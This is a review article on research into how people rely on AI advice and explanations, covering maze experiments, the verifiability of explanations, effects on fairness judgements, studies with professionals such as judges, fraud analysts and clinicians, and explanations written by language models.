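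People leave many explanations unread. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether students would drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI's prediction. For some participants, one of the explanations included a hidden instruction to choose the answer the AI had not recommended. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

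This was a hard test because the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer about that student, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole experiment, people spent an estimated 46% less time on their second answer when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. They seem to have focused their attention on the cases where an explanation could change their decision.

Empty explanations also don't always increase reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI works. Participants guessed whether songs were winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. The 2019 experiment measured trust, and people can trust a system more without following more of its advice.

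### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the likely gain. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the problem alone. Many earlier explanations did not make checking much easier. For example, judging the ingredients on a plate of food one by one takes about as much effort as judging the whole plate.

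They tested this theory with mazes that had four exits, only one correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone. In the main version of the explanation, a coloured line marked the route to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the second and third reused some groups from earlier studies for comparison.

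| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without a drawn route | The route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 170 | Drawn route or written directions | Over-reliance was higher with written directions |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Over-reliance fell to zero with the most obvious display |
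| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Payment for working with or without the explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve at a glance, the drawn route made no noticeable difference. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also made decisions more accurate. In 25-by-25 mazes, the effect was unclear, because the estimate was compatible with anything from a small increase in over-reliance to a clear reduction.

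Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" described the same route but were tedious to follow. People who received them accepted about as much wrong advice as people given no explanation. This counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If they did, the directions should have increased over-reliance even if nobody followed them.

In the third study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this display accepted wrong advice. Together they made only about 45 decisions on wrong advice, so the true rate could still be a few percent. The display is also unrealistic, because an AI that could tell its route had crossed a wall could have looked for another route before giving advice.

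The effect of the bonus also fits the theory. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 80% of the time loses the bonus on one maze in five. Checking every route perfectly would be worth 10 cents a maze with the larger bonus, but a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking would be worth 2.5 cents even with the larger bonus. People have less reason to check as an AI improves, although each remaining mistake may be just as harmful.

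For the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted a method psychologists use to measure how much people will give up to avoid mental effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with advice alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the lower payment moved closer to the amount at which the participant would find both options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

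These studies show that people respond to effort and reward when they know how to check an answer, for example by following a line through a maze. They are weaker evidence about decisions where extra effort may reveal nothing, such as judging who wrote a hotel review. In Haduong and Smith's study, people judging hotel reviews worked longer when they could lose money, but they hardly made better decisions.

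### Whether the explanation lets people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding a way through a large maze may require trying every passage, but checking a proposed route only requires following it.

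Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Suppose someone classifies 80% of images correctly alone and works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If they can always tell when the AI is right, they will accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves with 80% accuracy. Their overall accuracy will be 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%.

When the question is whether a maze has a way out, a drawn route lets people check the AI's answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be yes. A broken line is less conclusive, because a different route might exist. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, though, a broken line always meant wrong advice, and participants could learn this during practice rounds with feedback.

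A feature chart for the invented defendant in the reoffending example fails the test. A participant can confirm that he has six earlier offences and that the points for each feature are added correctly, but the chart would be the same whether or not he went on to reoffend. At best, it might reveal an obvious flaw, such as a large contribution from a fact unrelated to crime.

Fok and Weld explain why flaws in an explanation seldom help people judge the advice. An AI can be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

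Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people verify an answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that fact in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlighted words. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the critic liked the film. An explanation can also be useful for a single decision without being faithful to the model. For example, a valid route proves that a maze has an exit even if the AI found the exit in some other way.

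Fok and Weld's table of earlier research lists 29 results. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the advice and the AI's confidence.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which is realistic but makes the theory hard to refute, because someone could decide after a successful experiment that its explanations must have been verifiable. A fairer test would have independent judges rate the explanations before the experiment.

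### Comparing explanations with intuition

In many decisions, people can't verify the answer, so they have to judge the explanation by what they already believe. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while making such decisions. Half predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases with AI advice, half explained with feature contributions and half with examples. The AI was right on 10 of the 16.

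Chen and colleagues found three ways people came to override the AI. Some had a strong feeling about the answer. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature, such as age. Still others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable in a particular case.

| | No AI | Feature contributions | Examples |
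|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Profession | 60% | 64% | 71% |

When shown feature contributions, people accepted more wrong advice and gained little or no accuracy overall. They often deferred to the AI when they had no strong intuition. In four of the ten cases where a participant abandoned a correct answer about a profession, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

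However, examples may have worked better mainly because they showed participants whether the AI had been right about two similar people, rather than because of intuition. Each example came with both the AI's prediction and the correct answer. In the published counts, when the AI was wrong about the current case and both examples, participants gave the right answer in 20 of 23 cases. When it was wrong about the current case but right about at least one example, they did so in only 14 of 55. That rate of 25% is close to the 21% for wrong advice with feature contributions.

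Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing the AI's mistakes on similar cases. Some of those cases may have been easier, since participants' first answers were right in 15 of the 23 but only 23 of the 55. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, and most participants had graduate degrees and experience with AI. Examples do not always protect people from wrong advice. In the larger bird experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, examples made people give up more correct answers than they did with no explanation.

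### Judgements of fairness

An explanation can also lead people to override an AI because they object to how it works. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI advice. One group saw no explanation, another saw the biographies with job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw them with gender-related words highlighted, such as "husband" and "wife".

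The AI's mistakes followed stereotypes, so it labeled some women who were professors as teachers and some men who were teachers as professors. Its advice fitted the stereotype on 12 biographies and was correct for half of them. The published results can be converted into rates for these 12.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gender-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 54% | 49% |
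| Correct advice rejected | 31% | 32% | 36% |
| Average fairness rating, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |

People who saw gender-related words considered the AI less fair and overrode it more often than those who saw job-related words. But they were no better at choosing which advice to override. Across both groups with explanations, people who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its advice, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who gave lower ratings rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice.

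The highlighting changed the gap between mistakes about women and mistakes about men. Without explanations, people mistook women professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than men professors. The gap was 24 points when the explanations highlighted job-related words and 10 points when they highlighted gender-related words. It shrank in the gender-related group partly because people mistook more men professors for teachers. That group's final decisions were fairer by this measure, but no more accurate.

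Participants rated fairness only after they had finished, so some may have called the AI unfair because they had already overridden it many times. The effect sizes are consistent with fairness judgements influencing reliance. Participants who rated the AI one point less fair overrode it about 5 more times per 100 decisions, and the two groups given explanations differed by one point in fairness ratings and 4.5 overrides per 100 decisions. But gender-related words are also irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, so participants may have rejected the advice because the AI seemed incompetent rather than unfair.

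### Explanations that are wrong

The explanations discussed so far mostly described the AI accurately. In practice, explanations can be inaccurate, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that some methods produce different explanations for the same data and model. An explanation can also misdescribe the subject even when the advice is correct. For example, the AI might identify a bird correctly but describe a beak that the bird doesn't have.

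Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how incorrect explanations affected 136 people identifying birds. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. This may be because experts can dismiss a false description that beginners have to take seriously.

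The harm can continue after people stop using the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Those who received correct advice with incorrect explanations made worse decisions with the AI and did worse on their own afterwards. They had apparently learned false rules from the explanations. Similarly, if a correct prediction about an applicant came with the false explanation that the applicant's school produces weak students, an admissions officer could go on believing that explanation for years.

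Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations of correct advice influenced people even in logic puzzles, where careful reasoning could have exposed the flaws in the explanations. They call this the "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect". People who trust a correct answer may also trust the explanation that comes with it.

Researchers deliberately made some of these explanations wrong, so we can't tell from the results how much harm a slightly inaccurate feature chart would do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that earlier research has not established how people's understanding changes as explanations become gradually less correct. A false explanation might lower accuracy by making people distrust the AI, without teaching them anything false. But distrust does not as easily explain why people performed worse after they stopped using the AI.

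### Making people think first

The best-known remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice. Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs in 2021 using photographs of food. In one, people answered before they saw the advice, and in another, they had to wait for the explanation to appear. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the designs work by making it less convenient to rely on the AI.

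People using these designs also accepted correct advice less often. If people reject more advice whether it is right or wrong, they make more mistakes when the AI is more accurate than they are. Participants in the 2021 experiment also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If an employer introduced such a design, staff might rush through their first answer to get to the advice.

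Later results on answering before seeing the advice are also less encouraging. In the 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the advice from the start. Two reanalyses of earlier data suggested that answering first changes how much people rely on advice without helping them choose which advice to follow. Thinking first should help most when people know enough to form a useful opinion or when the explanation gives them something to check, which is why Fok and Weld expect verifiable explanations to make cognitive forcing more effective.

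Fok and Weld describe systems meant to keep people from accepting a recommendation without thinking. These systems present evidence for and against several options but don't recommend any of them. A recruiter, for example, would see the strengths and weaknesses of both candidates. This approach takes more time and effort, as do explanations that users can question.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest showing people the AI's record on similar cases. This requires cases with known outcomes, and a recruiter has those only for people the company hired. Larger rewards for correct decisions can make people check the AI's advice more, but only where checking is possible. Removing gender-related words from an explanation might make people consider the AI fairer, but it could also hide a real bias and lead them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

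### Experiments that could tell the causes apart

Fok and Weld propose a variation on the maze task that could separate several of these causes. Participants would judge which of three exits is nearest, rather than whether the maze has a way out. A drawn route to the recommended exit would no longer prove the answer, because participants would also need to know how long the other two routes are. They predict that showing one route would not produce complementary performance but showing all three would. Adding a group that sees an empty statement, such as "The AI compared the possible routes", would also test whether people treat any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

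| What people see with the advice | If any explanation signals competence | If people weigh the effort of checking | If people need to verify the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty statement | More wrong advice accepted | No change | No change |
| The route to the recommended exit | More wrong advice accepted | Slightly less accepted | Little or no change |
| The routes to all three exits | More wrong advice accepted | Much less accepted | Much less accepted |

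The effort and verification theories make similar predictions here because they overlap. People need a way to check the advice, and checking has to be worth the effort. Researchers could distinguish the theories by offering a larger bonus on two different tasks. If the explanation is a set of written directions through a maze, people could earn more by carefully checking the directions against the maze, so over-reliance should fall. If it is a feature chart about a defendant, the verification theory predicts no improvement however large the bonus, because nothing in the chart proves whether the advice is right.

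To test the role of intuition, researchers could independently vary whether the advice is correct and whether the explanation is true. The most informative case is correct advice with a visibly false explanation. If people respond only to the presence of an explanation, they will accept this advice as often as correct advice with a true explanation. If they compare the reasons with their own knowledge, they will reject it more often. Experts should then reject it more than beginners do, unless the experts can also see that the answer is right. Morrison and colleagues found that false explanations made people less accurate, which suggests that content matters, at least when people are identifying birds.

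To test whether people override the AI because its reasons seem unfair, researchers could repeat the experiment on professors and teachers with a comparison group that sees irrelevant but harmless words highlighted, such as the days of the week. If this group overrides the AI as often as participants who see "husband" and "wife" highlighted, both groups are probably reacting to the words' irrelevance rather than to unfairness.

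## Testing explanations with professionals

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. Professionals might use explanations better because they know enough to recognise a bad reason, and Wang and Yin found that explanations helped more on the task people felt they knew about. But professionals may also ignore an explanation that doesn't fit their own way of reasoning.

### Judges, therapists and police officers

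Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight sitting judges in two American states. The judges already used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial. A table then turns the scores into a recommendation about release. The judges thought aloud as they read invented cases and made a decision with the recommendation in front of them. They then saw counterfactuals, such as what the system would have recommended if the defendant had missed one hearing instead of two, and could revise their decision. Each judge's earlier decision served as the comparison because there was no control group.

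All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical facts in the counterfactuals for real ones. Once they understood, they generally ignored the counterfactuals, although a judge who learned from one that an old conviction had changed the recommendation could have asked what the crime was. The last four judges had a longer tutorial with examples of how to use the counterfactuals, but responded in the same way. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the obstacle, because judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not how a system would have rated a different defendant.

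Each judge completed only about four cases. Counterfactuals did not change the judges' decisions in this study, but the defendants were invented, so there were no real outcomes to show whether different decisions would have been better.

Counterfactuals had more influence on therapists. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) summarises an experiment in which seven therapists and ten laypeople judged how well stroke survivors moved. Over-reliance was 21% lower with counterfactuals than with feature importance, although both groups preferred feature importance. Perhaps counterfactuals suited this task because therapists already think about how a patient's movement would have to change to become normal. The summary gives no results for advice without an explanation, so counterfactuals may also have increased over-reliance, but by less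 than feature importance did.

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, compared 12 retired Dutch police officers with 180 people recruited online. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose where to send a patrol, saw an AI's choice and made a final decision. One group saw only the AI's choice, and the others also saw an explanation in text, charts or both.

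Among the lay participants, the type of explanation made no significant difference to any measure of appropriate trust. Each group had only about three officers, so the researchers could report the officers' results only descriptively. Officers who saw text and charts together reported more trust than the other officers (61 against 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but did not make better choices. On average, officers chose correctly in four rounds and laypeople in three. The AI was right in four, so the officers did no better than if they had always followed it. One officer thought it fundamentally wrong to use AI for this work, an objection that explaining individual recommendations does not address.

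### Fraud analysts

Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts show how much the set-up can affect the result. The analysts review orders that an online retailer's AI rates as too risky to approve automatically but not risky enough to reject. The earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used orders selected so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly when they saw only the order details, 51% when they also saw the AI's risk score, and 57% to 60% when they saw the score with an explanation.

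Jesus and colleagues report that the gain from explanations was not statistically significant, although a later paper describes it as significant. The analysts missed at least 64% of the fraud in every condition. They may have approved too many orders because fraud is much rarer in their normal work.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could also pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The researchers added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random facts about the order and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts judged 500 orders in each condition.

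| What analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Revenue lost through mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP explanation | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 11.6% |
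| Score and random facts | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The times include ten extra minutes for each order passed to a senior colleague. The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The three real explanations added no significant benefit, and two of them significantly slowed the analysts down. Analysts felt surer of their decisions with real explanations than with fake ones, but their decisions were about equally good with both. With 500 orders in each condition, the difference in accuracy between two conditions has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

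The last column matters because the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts. The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud, while rejecting a genuine one costs $80. The $80 consists of a $50 expected loss on the sale, since half of the rejected customers would pay another way, and $30 for the 10% chance of losing a customer worth $300 in future sales. Approving every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but it would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, assuming fraudulent and genuine orders were worth the same on average.

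### Clinicians

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared the same advice with and without an explanation, which many recent studies of clinicians do not do. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 lung cases each. They compared explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. The format affected how long doctors took and how much they trusted the AI, but not their accuracy. The doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so no format could have raised accuracy much. Every condition included an explanation, so the study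 cannot show whether doctors needed one.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a larger effect from citations, which doctors can check. With help from a language model, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. RAIR was 77% when the model's answer had a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't, but RSR was 35% with a citation and 92% without one. The switching gap was 12 points with citations and 26 without, so doctors distinguished correct from wrong advice less well when it came with a source. Answers were grouped by whether they had a supporting citation, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

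Explanations might be more useful where doctors reject good advice. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (2025), doctors misjudged 29% of cases despite highly accurate advice. The AI gave no explanations, and some doctors asked for them when it disagreed with their judgment. The researchers recommend adding explanations but did not test them.

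### Three meanings of expertise

The 2025 review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that whether the advice was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than expertise or explanations. The effects of expertise may be less consistent partly because the term can mean knowledge of the subject, familiarity with the AI or confidence in oneself.

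Expertise appears to reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The effect on under-reliance is less clear. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior trainees. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. That suggests some under-reliance, but the professors' disagreements may also have involved harder images. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*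 describes a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts.

Familiarity with an AI could reduce both kinds of mistake if people learn where it fails. The judges had beliefs about this. One followed recommendations at the extremes of the risk scale and looked more closely at cases in the middle, while another considered the system useless for domestic violence. Such beliefs would improve reliance only if they were true, and judges rarely get the feedback to find out. Even immediate feedback may not be enough. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians learned after each of 21 cases whether the AI had been right. They still accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected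 16% of the correct advice, although they trusted the wrong advice less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

Self-confidence should make people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect, which reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found this pattern among 47 trained tutors, compared with 48 people recruited online. Both groups studied guidelines on praising students, then judged whether tutors' comments followed them. They judged 20 comments in each condition, and the AI was right about 16 of the 20.

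| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 70% | 74% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, without seeing its advice | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, after seeing its advice | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, without seeing its advice | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, after seeing its advice | 21% | 13% |

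Wrong advice misled the tutors less than the other participants, but correct advice also helped them less. The tutors were no more accurate on their own, so greater knowledge does not explain why they resisted the advice. Confidence might, although the researchers did not measure it. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, and the guidelines may have removed any advantage they started with. Across both groups, written reasons increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation made people significantly more accurate, and both took longer to read.

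Researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing only job titles. Vereschak and colleagues advise asking participants about their experience and self-confidence. Researchers should also test what participants can do without the AI.

### Small samples and rare mistakes

Professionals are scarce and busy. The three fraud analysts were the company's entire team, so the researchers randomly assigned orders, rather than analysts, to conditions, which gave them thousands of decisions to compare. This works well for finding out what helps a particular team, but three people cannot represent a profession. The sequence of conditions also matters, because the analysts saw SHAP explanations early and fake ones last, when they may have already learned to ignore explanations. Mixing the conditions, or giving each person a different sequence, avoids that problem.

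Researchers can also discard unpromising explanations before testing them with professionals. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend training a model to predict the right answer from everything a user would see, including the explanation. If the explanation does not improve the model's predictions, it may contain little useful information. The results of this method agreed with the analysts' results on fraud, but the model does not imitate human judgement, so promising explanations still need to be tested with people.

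A good AI makes few mistakes, so researchers often add more to their experiments. The radiologists received wrong suggestions on 12 of their last 40 mammograms, and the nurses and physicians on 11 of 21 cases. The extra mistakes can make over-reliance look like the main problem when it is not. If the nurses and physicians behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 cases they would accept 25 pieces of wrong advice and reject 156 pieces of correct advice. These are rough estimates, because they would probably trust a better AI more. Researchers should weight the rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice by the AI's real accuracy, and check both rates again in longer trials with the real error rate.

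Researchers also need to know how often professionals would have made the same mistake without the AI, or they might blame the AI for all of these mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden from them, physicians gave the same diagnosis as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40%. The difference was not statistically significant.

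### Disputed answers and legal responsibility

Researchers may learn the right answer to a case late or never. Fraud studies can avoid this problem by using old cases, because the retailer eventually learns which orders were fraudulent. Old cases work less well for bail, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In the policing experiment, the researchers chose which locations to count as correct, so the results do not show whether participants' decisions would have prevented a crime.

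In medicine, a panel of experts can set the standard for judging decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), five specialists scored every possible treatment before 228 physicians made their choices, so a reasonable second choice did not count as a complete failure. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) accepted any insulin dose within 20% of the panel's if it changed the dose in the same direction. Panels can be wrong, though, and participants may have good reason to disagree with them, so researchers can check whether their conclusions hold for the cases on which the panel members agreed.

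Legal responsibility is harder to reproduce. A judge who detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction could violate that person's rights, but the same misunderstanding harms nobody in an interview. Responsibility also affects who takes part. Serving Dutch officers were reluctant to join the policing study because of discussions about the EU's AI Act, so the researchers recruited retired ones.

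Workplace rules can lead people to follow AI advice whether or not they trust it. One judge reported being asked to follow the risk system's recommendations so that officials could evaluate it, although its developer says judges are free to disagree. That judge's agreement with the system is therefore weak evidence of trust. Researchers should find out who is responsible for mistakes, whether people must justify overriding the AI, and what managers expect, then build the same rules into the experiment. They should also give participants the choices they would have at work, as the second fraud experiment did by letting analysts ask a senior colleague.

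Even so, one analyst found the experiment much less stressful than real work because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. At work, analysts also receive regular feedback on their mistakes, which might teach them when an explanation is worth reading. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore suggest letting analysts practise with each kind of explanation, reviewing their performance with them, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards.

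## Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the earlier experiments were mostly charts, highlighted words or examples of similar cases. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can explain its advice in ordinary sentences. An admissions officer might read that an applicant will probably finish the degree because her marks rose every year and her teacher praised her persistence. This is easier to read than a chart of feature contributions. But the chart is calculated from the model, while the sentences only give reasons to believe the answer and may not describe how the AI reached it.

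Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve their goals. Language models are good at writing plausible text, but plausible text may be neither faithful nor useful.

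An explanation written by a language model can also be false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to support the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third and cited evidence from Wikipedia. When they asked it to refute the claim, it wrote with equal confidence that he ranks fifth, which is correct.

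### How fluent text affects reliance

Si and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on explanations written by language models. They recruited 80 people, 16 for each of five groups, to judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims had been written by other people to fool readers. Participants without help judged 59% correctly. Those who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation judged 74% correctly, about the same as those who read passages from Wikipedia (73%). The ChatGPT group took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the Wikipedia group.

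Readers of ChatGPT's explanations were right 87% of the time when its verdict was right but only 35% of the time when the verdict was wrong. People without help were right 49% of the time on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the experiment could not show whether the verdict or the explanation had misled people.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this and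 got no feedback.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the published results for correct and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer tended to sound more likely.

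People accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, when the answers came with explanations. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of greater over-reliance. Explanations had a much larger effect on people's curiosity. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it also gave an explanation. A wrong answer that seems complete may therefore keep users from asking questions that could have revealed the mistake.

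Follow-up questions are not a reliable safeguard, though. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

### The used-car experiment

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1. Its 240 participants judged the asking prices of 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts set the correct answers. The four groups of 60 differed in whether they read explanations written by the model and whether they saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

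| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The study uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of decisions that were correct. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points without the separate assessments and by 3.8 points with them, in both cases because people accepted more correct advice. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in the example of the admissions officers, accuracy rose because people accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right.

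The separate assessments show how people can mistake agreement within AI advice for evidence that the advice is correct. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80% but reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants may have seen agreement as two appraisers reaching the same conclusion, but both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Agreement was no sign that the advice was correct, but participants had little to gain by questioning it because they received a fixed fee.

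Turning a feature chart into sentences may not help either. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's electricity use, using language models as the readers. Written explanations did not improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, and a control with empty text suggested that the mere presence of text raised their confidence. The study provides little evidence of how people would respond, but it is a reason to run the experiment with people.

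### Sources and contradictions as warning signs

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that led people to rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. With links to sources alone, people accepted 6 percentage points more of the correct answers and 10 points fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links eliminated most of the drop in accepted wrong answers.

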